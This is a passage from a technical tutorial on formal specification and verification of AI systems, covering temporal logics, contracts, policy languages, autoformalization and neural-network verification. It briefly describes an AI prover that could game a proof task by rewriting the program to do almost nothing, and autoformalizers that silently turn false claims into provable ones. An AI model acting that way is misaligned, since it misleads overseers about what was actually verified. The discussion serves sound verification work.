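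The third use is export to a proof assistant, where an engineer can prove that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. The first version exported only to Agda. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The proof assistant accepts Vehicle's result about the network without rechecking it, so an error in Vehicle or in Marabou could produce a false theorem. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle at least compares the network file's fingerprint with that of the file it verified, which prevents an engineer from retraining the network and keeping the old proof.

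CAISAR, the platform of Alberti and colleagues, has a different emphasis. Its specifications use WhyML, an existing language for verifying ordinary programs, and it can pass them to nine different verifiers. The following goal requires a retrained adviser to give nearly the same score for "clear of conflict" as the old one:

```
goal retrained_adviser_agrees:
  let old_net = Model.read_model "old.onnx" in
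  let new_net = Model.read_model "new.onnx" in
  forall x. valid_encounter x ->
    let gap = (old_net @@ x)[0] .- (new_net @@ x)[0] in
    (-10.0:t) .<= gap .<= (10.0:t)
```

The operator `@@` applies a network to an input, and `valid_encounter` stands for the ranges of the five variables. The goal is the property itself, not the negation that a VNN-LIB file contains, and CAISAR negates it automatically. CAISAR can also combine the two networks and the subtraction into a single network, so that a verifier made for one network can check the pair. According to the CAISAR 2.0 announcement, this works only for particular patterns of specification.

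Neither language makes the underlying verifiers more powerful. Marabou accepts only linear constraints and a single kind of quantifier, so Vehicle rejects specifications that use anything else. It identifies which part of the specification caused the problem, which matters because some of its example specifications are more than 300 lines long.

### The order of actions

The refund agent's rules mostly concern what must happen before or after something else. Linear temporal logic on finite traces, usually written LTL$_f$, expresses such rules about a session that ends. Its basic statements are true or false at each action, for example "this action is a refund". For a trace of $n$ actions, its operators have the following meanings at position $i$:

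- $X\varphi$ ("next"): there is an action $i+1$, and $\varphi$ holds there.
- $F\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds at some position from $i$ to $n$.
- $G\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds at every position from $i$ to $n$.
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ holds at some position $j$ from $i$ to $n$, and $\varphi$ holds at every position from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use this logic in ContrAgent, a system that checks agents' tool calls. One of their examples is a shop that allows no refund before approval and none above 42 dollars. A natural first attempt is

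$$(\neg\text{refund}\;U\;\text{approve}) \;\wedge\; G(\text{refund} \rightarrow \text{amount} \le 42).$$

Now suppose that a customer asks for a refund on an item that the policy excludes. The agent checks the order, finds that it isn't eligible, and politely refuses. It has done everything right, but the session fails the formula, because "until" requires an approval to occur eventually and there was none. The repair is the weak "until", written $W$, which also accepts a session in which the awaited event never comes:

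$$\varphi\,W\,\psi \;=\; (\varphi\,U\,\psi) \vee G\varphi.$$

The corrected rule is

$$(\neg\text{refund}\;W\;\text{approve}) \;\wedge\; G(\text{refund} \rightarrow \text{amount} \le 42).$$

| Session | With strong "until" | With weak "until" |
|---|---|---|
| Check order, approve, refund $40 | Passes | Passes |
| Refund $40, approve | Fails | Fails |
| Approve, refund $50 | Fails | Fails |
| Check order, refuse | Fails | Passes |

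Strong until combines a safety property with a liveness property, since $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ is equivalent to $(\varphi\,W\,\psi) \wedge F\psi$. The shop wanted only the safety property, which is weak until, $\varphi\,W\,\psi$. It is easy to use the strong version by mistake. In the work of Xiao and colleagues, the main example uses the strong version, requiring an approval in every session, while a list of rule patterns in the appendix uses the weak one.

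The corrected rule limits each refund but not the number of refunds, so an agent with one approval could still pay 80 dollars in two refunds of 40. ContrAgent can count calls, so adding $G(\text{number of refunds} \le 1)$ closes that gap for a session about a single order. The logic also has no variables that range over orders, so in a session about two orders, an approval for one could allow a refund on the other. To prevent this, an engineer needs either a separate copy of the rule for each order or a basic statement that compares order numbers.

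LTL$_f$ can also require something to happen later, as in $G(\text{refund} \rightarrow F\,\text{confirm})$, which requires the agent to send a confirmation after every refund. This is a liveness requirement, but the rule has either held or failed once the session ends, because the trace is then complete. Software can translate any LTL$_f$ formula into a monitor that checks a session one action at a time.

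The logic represents the order of actions but not the time between them. In ContrAgent, $X$ refers to the agent's next action, whether it comes a second or an hour later, so a rule such as "reply within a day" needs a basic statement about clock time. ContrAgent's implementation has one, although Xiao and colleagues leave it out of their formal model.

### Physical signals

Distances, speeds and temperatures vary continuously, and often it matters by how much a system kept within a limit. Signal temporal logic, or STL, replaces the true-or-false statements of LTL$_f$ with inequalities between measured quantities and attaches time intervals to the operators. For example,

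$$G_{[0,60]}\big(d < 8 \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,2]}\,(v \le 1)\big)$$

requires a delivery robot, throughout the first minute, to slow to 1 metre per second or less within two seconds whenever it comes closer than 8 metres to a person.

Besides a verdict, STL gives each signal a robustness score, which measures how far the signal is from breaking the rule. The score $r$ at time $t$ is built up from the parts of the formula:

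$$
\begin{aligned}
r(g \ge 0,\, t) &= g(t)\\
r(\neg\varphi,\, t) &= -\,r(\varphi, t)\\
r(\varphi \wedge \psi,\, t) &= \min\big(r(\varphi,t),\, r(\psi,t)\big)\\
r(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} r(\varphi, t')\\
r(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} r(\varphi, t')
\end{aligned}
$$

"Always" returns the worst score over time, and "eventually" returns the best. "Until" finds the worst score up to each possible moment of $\psi$, then returns the best of these.

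Suppose the rule is that the distance $d$ must always be at least 5 metres, and the sensor records 9, 7, 5.4 and 6.2 metres. The inequality is $d - 5 \ge 0$, so the four samples score 4, 2, 0.4 and 1.2, and the score for the whole recording is the minimum, 0.4. A positive score means that the rule held, a negative score means that it failed, and zero is a borderline case. In this example, the size of the score is also a margin for sensor error, so the verdict is still correct if every reading was wrong by less than 0.4 metres.

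Signal temporal logic (STL) is useful for finding failures because it can score how strongly a run satisfies or violates a property. If one simulated run scores 4 and another 0.4, both pass, but the second is closer to failing, so a search program can try similar runs next. A pass/fail result would not distinguish the two. Breach, a MATLAB toolbox, searches simulations this way, and the RTAMT library computes scores for recorded or live signals.

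A score from samples covers only the sampled moments. If the readings are a second apart and the distance can change by 2 metres per second, the robot could have come as close as 4.8 metres between the readings of 5.4 and 6.2, which would break the rule. The score can also depend on the choice of units. If a rule combines a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second, taking the minimum compares numbers in different units, so switching the distance to centimetres can change which one determines the score. Engineers usually divide each quantity by a typical value first, but then they have to decide how many metres of distance should count the same as one metre per second.

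### Duties on both sides

An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption $A$ about a component's environment with a guarantee $G$ from the component. If $\llbracket M \rrbracket$ is the set of traces that component $M$ can produce, then $M$ fulfils the contract when

$$\llbracket M \rrbracket \subseteq G \cup \overline{A},$$

that is, when every trace either satisfies the guarantee or breaks the assumption. Contracts aren't a rival to the languages above, because an engineer still has to write $A$ and $G$ in one of them. In ContrAgent both are LTL$_f$ formulas. A contract for the refund agent could be:

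- **Assumption:** the policy service always returns valid authorisation data.
- **Guarantee:** the agent never refunds more than the authorised amount.

Separating assumptions from guarantees helps to assign responsibility. If the agent pays out too much because the policy service returned a corrupted limit, the contract shows that the fault lies with the service. Xiao and colleagues distinguish an assumption from a trigger. A customer's request for a refund is a trigger, so it belongs in the guarantee, as in "if the customer asks, the agent checks the order". If it were an assumption, the contract would guarantee nothing in sessions where no customer asks.

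Once the assumption is broken, the agent can do anything without violating the contract. If the policy service sent corrupted data, for example, a refund of 4,000 dollars would not violate it. A limit that must always hold, such as the cap of 42 dollars, should therefore have its own contract with an assumption that is always true. An assumption that can never be true is worse, because every component satisfies such a contract. ContrAgent automatically checks for assumptions that can never be true.

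Contracts also connect components. If a payment service assumes that no request exceeds the authorised amount, and the agent's gate guarantees this, an engineer can verify the two separately. The car example has the same structure, because the proof about the road assumes only the property the network guarantees.

### One request at a time

Many companies already use rule languages to decide who may open which file, and the same languages can decide whether an agent may make a tool call. Two examples are Datalog, a logic language built from facts and rules, and Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon. In Datalog, the refund rule is short:

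```
permit(refund, Order) :-
  approved(Order), amount(Order, A), A <= 42.
```

It permits a refund on an order if there is an approval for that order and the amount is at most 42. The variable `Order` ties the approval to the refund, which the LTL$_f$ formula could not do so easily. In Cedar, with the amount in cents, the rule is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.approved && context.amount_cents <= 4200 };
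```

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, so this one policy is enough, provided that no other policy permits refunds.

Neither rule contains a temporal operator, so each relies only on the fact `approved` or the field `context.approved` to establish that approval came before the refund. Other software has to record the approval and supply it with each request. If that software sets this value too early, the rule permits a refund before it has been approved.

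Datalog and Cedar policies can't require anything to happen after a call. Xiao and colleagues point this out for FORGE, a system that enforces Datalog policies on groups of agents. A FORGE policy can require an earlier approval but not a later confirmation, because every check ends in permit or deny, and an agent that never sends the confirmation makes no request to deny. For rules about a single call, however, Datalog and Cedar are probably the better choice, because more people can read them and they have no "until" operator to get wrong.

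### How often a language model misbehaves

Whether a reply is honest or harmful depends on its meaning, and no one can prove such a property for every message that a customer might type. An engineer can still specify a collection of situations and ask how often the model behaves well in them. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, designed a language for this purpose. A Lumos program describes how to generate a random prompt, what to do with the reply, and what counts as success. A simplified program for the refund agent is:

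```
estimateProb 0.05 500 "Clopper-Pearson":
  problem := sample(weights(problems))
  demand  := sample(weights(NB(problem)))
  prompt  := format("{problem} {demand}", problem + demand)
  reply   := L(prompt)
toEstimate(J_honest(reply) = 1)
```

The first line specifies 500 runs and a standard 95% confidence interval. The prompts come from a graph in which each node holds a piece of text, such as "The kettle arrived broken" or "I want my money back today", and an edge connects two pieces that make sense together. The program picks a problem and one of its neighbours (`NB`), then combines them into a message. `L` is the language model under test, and `J_honest` is an outside judge, either a program or another model, that returns 1 for an honest reply.

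Graphs suit conversations particularly well. In one example, Chaudhary and colleagues start from a graph of questions intended to elicit harmful answers, with edges between questions of similar meaning. The program follows these edges to ask three different questions in turn, adding each reply to the conversation. The run succeeds only if the judge finds all three replies safe. Lumos can also pass a sampled scene to an image tool, so users can specify driving situations for a model that interprets pictures.

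The statistics require every run to be independent and to follow the same distribution. Lumos starts each run from the same program state, but it can't control the external tools. If the judge retains earlier replies, or its provider updates it halfway through, the interval is no longer valid.

Two important parts of the specification are outside the language: the weights that determine how often each prompt appears, and the judge. If the engineer gives every problem equal weight but most real customers ask about late deliveries, the estimated rate is for a different mix of problems than real customers have. And if the judge accepts "your refund is being processed" when nobody has processed anything, the program counts a false reply as honest.

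### Matching the requirement to the language

| Requirement | Language | Available checker | What cannot be said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between a network's inputs and outputs | VNN-LIB 2.0 | The verifiers in the annual competition, within the features each supports | "For every input there is some other input such that ..."; sines and square roots |
| The same, in ordinary units or with calculations around the network | Vehicle, CAISAR | Marabou for Vehicle; nine verifiers for CAISAR | Anything that the verifier underneath doesn't accept |
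| Order of an agent's actions | LTL$_f$ | ContrAgent | Times in seconds, unless a basic statement reads a clock; rules for every order at once |
| Limits on physical signals over time | STL | RTAMT for recorded or live signals; Breach for simulations | Anything without a numerical measurement, such as whether a reply is polite |
| Duties shared between a component and its surroundings | Assume-guarantee contracts, with both parts in another language | ContrAgent, for LTL$_f$ | What the component must do once the assumption fails |
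| Permission for a single call | Datalog, Cedar | The language's own policy engine | That something must happen afterwards |
| How often a language model behaves well | Lumos | The statistical methods built into Lumos | That no prompt ever causes a failure |

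## Checking that a formal specification says what was meant

A specification can use a suitable language, contain no syntax errors and still describe the wrong requirement. This risk matters more now that AI systems write long proofs quickly. Anthropic reports that its language model Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

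Nobody needs to read a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem line by line, because Lean checks it. A reader only has to check the statement, that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n > 2$, and the few definitions it relies on. "This compression library is safe" has no agreed formal statement, so somebody has to write one. If that statement is wrong, even a flawless proof of it gives no assurance that the library is safe.

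### Fuzz tests as specifications

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project that took its specifications from existing tests. Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The tests were fuzz tests, which run a program on enormous numbers of random inputs and look for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs them continuously for open-source projects. Each test has a harness, a short program that passes the random bytes to the library's functions. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

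1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor design. It also inserts checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access, which might otherwise go unnoticed.
2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the test always passes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
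3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The theorem has roughly the form

$$\forall x\;\forall e:\; |x| < 64\text{ MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{run}(x, e) \text{ ends normally},$$

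where $x$ is the input and $e$ is any combination of operating-system responses and memory layout that the model allows. A run that violates memory safety or fails an assertion does not end normally. Some harnesses compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original, so their theorems also cover that property.

The project covered 239 harness entry points. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or roughly 600,000 lines for a typical program. The work took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026), whereas experts took about twenty person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. But the seL4 proof establishes much more, namely that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The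 proof is in the spec*, 2026).

Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing is unlikely to find because only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger them. An AI system asked to prove that a program can't crash could make the theorem true by rewriting the program to do almost nothing. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every change.

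The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget and no separately loaded libraries, on a modelled RISC-V processor, although most servers and laptops use other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a comparable proof for an x86 program eight days later, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem applies only to the patched version. Some theorems remain unproved, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications too.

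Anyone who relies on a finished proof has to trust the models of the processor and Linux, the Rocq kernel and the computer it runs on, and the harness. The harness is probably the weakest of these, because its author wrote it to find bugs efficiently and never meant it to define correct behaviour.

### What a fuzz test leaves out

Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that reads a stream of data in pieces. Each read should copy no more than the bytes that remain, but a bug makes the library compare the requested length with the total length of the stream. If a client reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end.

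The fuzz test opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On a first read, the remaining length equals the total length, so the bug has no effect. The theorem about the harness is true for every input up to 64 MB, but any program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries with published proofs and found that the harness called, on average, only 22.1% of a library's functions. The figure was 58% for the compression library zlib, 6.5% for the data-format library cJSON and under 1% for the networking library pupnp. These libraries may not be typical of all 123, because Anthropic chose to publish proofs for targets that needed no code changes. The percentages also overstate how much the harnesses cover, since a harness that calls every function may still call them in only one order.

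Their alternative is a harness that reads its input bytes as a list of operations, such as open, read, read, close, and skips any operation that the library's rules forbid. The rules about order are formulas in temporal logic. For example, $\neg\text{read}\;W\;\text{open}$ forbids a read before the first open. AI agents extracted these rules from each library's code and documentation and wrote the harnesses. The researchers then compared the harnesses with the documentation. The new harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average, and running them as ordinary fuzz tests exposed new bugs.

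Proving theorems about these harnesses is harder because the prover can no longer follow one fixed sequence of calls and needs an invariant that holds after any legal sequence, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the stream". Lim and colleagues have released the harnesses as open proof challenges for other researchers.

Lim and colleagues want a harness to represent every well-behaved client, but the one in their worked example leaves out some legal uses. It computes the length of each read as a byte modulo 64, which gives a number from 0 to 63. A client may legally fill the whole 64-byte buffer, and the original fuzz test always did so, but the new harness never does. It also takes the length of each stream from a single byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. A proof about this harness would therefore not cover every well-behaved client.

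### Two failures of autoformalization

Most requirements have no existing test to convert, but an AI system can translate them from natural language into a formal language, which is called autoformalization. Engineers also use AI systems to turn program code into a formal model. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude formalize a software kit in Lean and in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs.

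An imperfect translation is enough for finding bugs this way, because an engineer can confirm each bug in the original code, but claiming that the code has no bugs requires a perfect one. Tolmach and Klaus identify two ways the translation can fail.

One problem is a formal model that does not match the code. SysMoBench, a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, tests language models on writing TLA+ models of real systems. One task was to model etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

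In another case, an AI-written formal model of the coordination service ZooKeeper put all votes in a set. The real system keeps one current vote per server, and a new vote replaces the old one. If a server votes for A and then for B, the formal model contains both votes, so it could count a majority that would never occur in the real system. The leading AI models tested scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on conformance to the code.

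The second failure is a theorem that does not match the intent. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, provide a particularly clear example. They took a correct step of reasoning and deliberately changed the answer from 45 to 51:

$$3^x = 5, \quad\text{so}\quad 3^{x+2} = 51.$$

The step is false, because $3^{x+2} = 9 \cdot 3^x = 45$. A faithful translation would also be false. Kimina, a model trained for autoformalization, instead produced this:

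```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol `ℕ` makes $x$ a natural number, so the powers of three are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them equals 5. The assumption `h` is therefore impossible. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean accepts a proof that $3^{x+2} = 51$, and would also accept a proof that $3^{x+2} = 52$. When Kimina translated the original step, with the correct answer of 45, it made $x$ a real number, as it should have.

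### How often translations are wrong

Cornish and colleagues call this error silent correction: the input is invalid, but its translation is true. The opposite error, in which a valid input becomes a false statement, is error induction. Their benchmark looks for both in 12,784 original and altered steps of mathematical reasoning. An automatic prover tries to prove or refute each translation. Half of the inputs are originals and half are altered, so

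$$\text{share unfaithful} \;\ge\; \tfrac12 E + \tfrac12 S + N,$$

where $E$ is the share of original steps whose translation the prover refutes, $S$ is the share of altered steps whose translation it proves, and $N$ is the share of all inputs for which the system produces no valid statement. This assumes that nearly all the originals are correct and nearly all the altered steps are wrong. A weak prover can only lower the estimate, because it misses errors but doesn't invent them.

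Translations can also be unfaithful without affecting this score, so the benchmark can be used to identify bad translators but not to confirm that a translator is good. For instance, a system that translated every valid step as $0 = 0$ and every invalid one as $0 = 1$ would get a perfect score while discarding the content of every step.

All four models trained specifically for autoformalization often corrected errors silently, and the models that were best at translating correct steps did it most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks students' proofs, also found that incorrect steps were translated less faithfully than correct ones. Human experts judged 22 of 117 incorrect steps to be unfaithfully translated, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. One common cause was that the system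 repaired a student's small slip, such as a missing matrix transpose, during translation.

This asymmetry is bad for verification because engineers most need a faithful translation when the claim is false. If someone writes that a program never exceeds a limit when it sometimes does, a translator that changes the claim until it can be proved hides the bug.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a formal statement compiles but doesn't mean what the original did. It tested eight systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, and counted a translation as successful if it compiled and two language models both graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. The paper's own agent, which combined GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced 198 statements that compiled (87.2%), but only 131 (57.7%) also passed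 the grading. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and found real errors in 54, so more than a quarter of the statements that compiled had the wrong meaning.

Feedback from Lean produced most of the agent's gain in compiled statements, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the faithfulness test. An agent that keeps editing a statement until it compiles may end up with valid Lean that no longer expresses the intended theorem.

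In a test that allowed one attempt and no tools, GPT-5.2 as the judge accepted 83% of the translations from each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. A closer review classified only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations as translation errors and attributed most of the other rejections to the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly grading its own work, although the review method had agreed well with human reviewers on earlier cases.

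Textbook mathematics is also a relatively easy case, because Lean's library already defines most of the terms. The evidence on programs is more mixed. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, in which AI-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these faults. On CLEVER, a benchmark of verified programming in Lean, Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems, according to an abstract quoted by ScienceToStartup. The benchmark's own scoring method accepted 81.3%.

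A second model that checks the first one's output can help even if it makes mistakes. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes CriticLean, in which a model trained to detect unfaithful statements sends them back for another attempt. This raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 38% to 84%.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that no such improvement can be complete, because faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Their argument concerns whether a formal statement matches a text, and doesn't affect theorems that a proof assistant has checked. If they are right, no program can translate every text faithfully, but that doesn't determine how often a program fails on the texts that engineers write. The gains from GPT-5.2 to its successors show that the failure rate can fall a long way. The argument is a reason to keep specifications short and to test each one,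 since no general procedure will certify them all.

### Seven checks, in order

Suppose that an AI system has to translate the rule "the agent never refunds more than the authorised amount" for the gate in front of the refund agent's payment tool. With both amounts in cents, it writes:

```
theorem refund_within_limit (authorised refund : ℕ)
    (h : gate authorised refund = true) :
    authorised - refund ≥ 0
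```

In words, whenever the gate permits a refund, the authorised amount minus the refund is at least zero.

The easiest check is whether all the assumptions can hold at once. For the refund gate, an engineer looks for one refund that the gate permits, such as 4,000 cents when 4,000 are authorised. If none exists, the theorem is true only because the gate blocks everything. The same check catches Kimina's error, because an automatic prover can easily show that no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$.

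The refund theorem passes that check but fails the next one, a vacuity check, which tests whether the theorem constrains the program at all. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines $4000 - 8000$ as 0. The conclusion is therefore true for every pair of amounts, and the theorem would hold even for a gate that permits any refund. An engineer can discover this by deleting the assumption `h`, or by replacing the gate with one that approves every refund, and finding that the proof still works. Writing the conclusion as `refund ≤ authorised` fixes the problem.

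The third check is to evaluate the specification on examples that everyone agrees are good or bad. If it accepts a bad case, it is too weak, and if it rejects a good one, it is too strong. For example, the session in which the agent correctly refuses a refund is a good case that exposes the mistaken use of strong "until". Boundary cases are especially useful. A refund of exactly the authorised amount should pass, just as a read that exactly fills its buffer should be legal.

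These cases include only what somebody thought of, so in the fourth check the engineer deliberately changes, or mutates, the program. Each mutation should break the requirement, and the proof should then fail. If the gate is changed to allow one cent too much, the corrected theorem becomes false. But if the surrounding software is changed so that it no longer records earlier payments, the theorem remains true. The specification is therefore missing a requirement, because the theorem, like the earlier rule in temporal logic, limits each refund but not the number of refunds. Mutating the original text, as Cornish and colleagues did, tests the translator instead of the specification.

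In the fifth check, a different model translates the formal statement back into prose without seeing the original, and a person compares the two. This catches dropped conditions and changed types. For example, many readers would notice the wrong type in "Let $x$ be a natural number with $3^x = 5$". The check would probably not catch the faulty refund theorem, which would come back as "the authorised amount minus the refund is at least zero", a good paraphrase of the rule. The translation back can also contain errors, as it did in four of the cases that the experts on *LeanSide* marked as unfaithful.

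The sixth check, differential testing, can find where the gate in Lean behaves differently from the gate that the shop runs, which none of the earlier checks can do. It requires an executable model. Software runs both gates on the same generated inputs and compares the results. In the October project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. The researchers then compared it with the standard interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

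Testing can also expose faults in the software that a proof takes for granted. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified program that checks proofs inside an operating-system kernel. Its developers ran it and an existing checker on about 64 million altered inputs to test whether the compiled code behaved as the proof assumed. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the other checker had several bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib uncovered a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that executes Lean programs. The proof did not cover the runtime.

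The seventh check is human review, which has to settle questions that depend on what is actually needed, such as whether the authorised amount includes the delivery charge or whether store credit counts as a refund. No tool can answer these questions from the formula. Review is feasible only when the specification is small enough to read. Lim and colleagues left out the cryptography libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each has more than 2,000 functions, and nobody could properly review a harness that covered them. Even careful reviewers disagree. In one sample that Zhang and colleagues examined, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the translations.

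Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have verified and what the proof assumes. An accurate description of the refund gate would be that it permits no single refund above the authorised amount, provided that the Lean model matches the running code.

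## Proving a property of a trained neural network

Once an engineer has a specification they trust, a verifier can check a trained network against it. The verifier has to settle whether any input in an allowed region $X$ makes the network $f$ produce an unacceptable output:

$$\exists x \in X:\; f(x) \in \text{Bad}.$$

If no such counterexample exists, the property holds throughout the region.

A network small enough to analyse by hand shows how verifiers settle the question. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between $-1$ and $1$, and two hidden units:

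$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function $\max(0, z)$, which the aircraft adviser's networks also use. The property to prove is $y \le 2.5$. The values that enter the two units are $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$.

### Why the problem is hard

Each unit is either on, when it passes its value through, or off, when it outputs zero. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds its maximum. The small network has only four combinations of states, but the number can double with every extra unit, so a single aircraft adviser network has $2^{300}$ possible combinations.

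Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Solutions to these problems are easy to check, though. For a ReLU network, given the right combination of on and off units, a linear program can confirm that a counterexample exists.

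The proof of hardness turns a known hard problem into a question about a network. SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the annual verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, does this with 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$". One suitable construction gives the network an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each clause $j$, let $s_j$ be the sum of its three parts, here $p + (1 - q) + r$. The network has two outputs:

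$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_j \text{ReLU}(1 - s_j), \qquad y_2 = \sum_i \big(x_i - \text{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big).$$

Each term of $y_2$ equals the smaller of $x_i$ and $1 - x_i$, so $y_2 \le 0$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. For such inputs, $s_j$ is 0 when clause $j$ fails and at least 1 when it holds, so $y_1 \ge 1$ exactly when every clause holds. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input gives both $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

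The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case. In 2026, four of the thirteen competing verifiers solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, which had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness means that no known verifier is guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time, but it doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a useful network.

### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the smallest and largest value each unit can take. In the small network, $a$ and $b$ both lie between $-2$ and $2$, so each unit outputs at most 2 and $y \le 4$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove $y \le 2.5$. The output could reach 4 only if $a = 2$, which requires $x_2 = 1$, and $b = 2$, which requires $x_2 = -1$. Interval bounds don't capture this conflict because the method bounds $a$ and $b$ separately.

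Linear relaxation keeps the connection. The method known as CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1}.$$

With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the upper line is $z/2 + 1$. Substituting it for both units gives

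$$y \;\le\; \left(\tfrac{a}{2} + 1\right) + \left(\tfrac{b}{2} + 1\right) = x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The bound improves from 4 to 3 because the two occurrences of $x_2$ cancel. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution from the output back to the inputs, using the upper or lower line at each unit depending on the sign of its coefficient.

The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can greatly affect how tight the bound is. Setting $\alpha = 0$ for both units gives the lower bound $y \ge 0$, which is exact, while $\alpha = 1$ gives $y \ge 2x_1$ and so only $y \ge -2$. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for slopes that give tighter bounds.

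Other verifiers use zonotopes, symmetrical shapes that also record how several values depend on the same inputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, explains that limiting the number of terms that describe each zonotope makes the analysis faster but less precise. All these methods are sound, at least in exact arithmetic, but none is complete. For example, an upper bound of 3 doesn't show whether the small network's output can exceed 2.5.

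### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits an inconclusive problem into cases and computes new bounds for each. Start with the first unit of the small network. If it is off, only the second contributes, so $y \le b/2 + 1 \le 2$ and this case is finished. If it is on, its output is exactly $a$, and the bound is

$$y \;\le\; a + \tfrac{b}{2} + 1 = \tfrac{3}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + 1 \;\le\; 3.$$

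That is no better than before, so the verifier splits this case on the second unit. With both units on, $y = a + b = 2x_1 \le 2$. With the first on and the second off, $y = a \le 2$. The three cases cover every input, so $y \le 2$ everywhere, which proves the property. The bound is also exact, since $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ give $y = 2$.

Verifiers can split the inputs instead. Linear relaxation gives $y \le 4/3$ where $x_1 \le 0$, and $y \le 2.5$ on each of the two remaining quarters, which is just enough to prove the property. Splitting inputs works well for the aircraft adviser's networks, which have five inputs each, but poorly for an image with 150,528 colour values. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ones.

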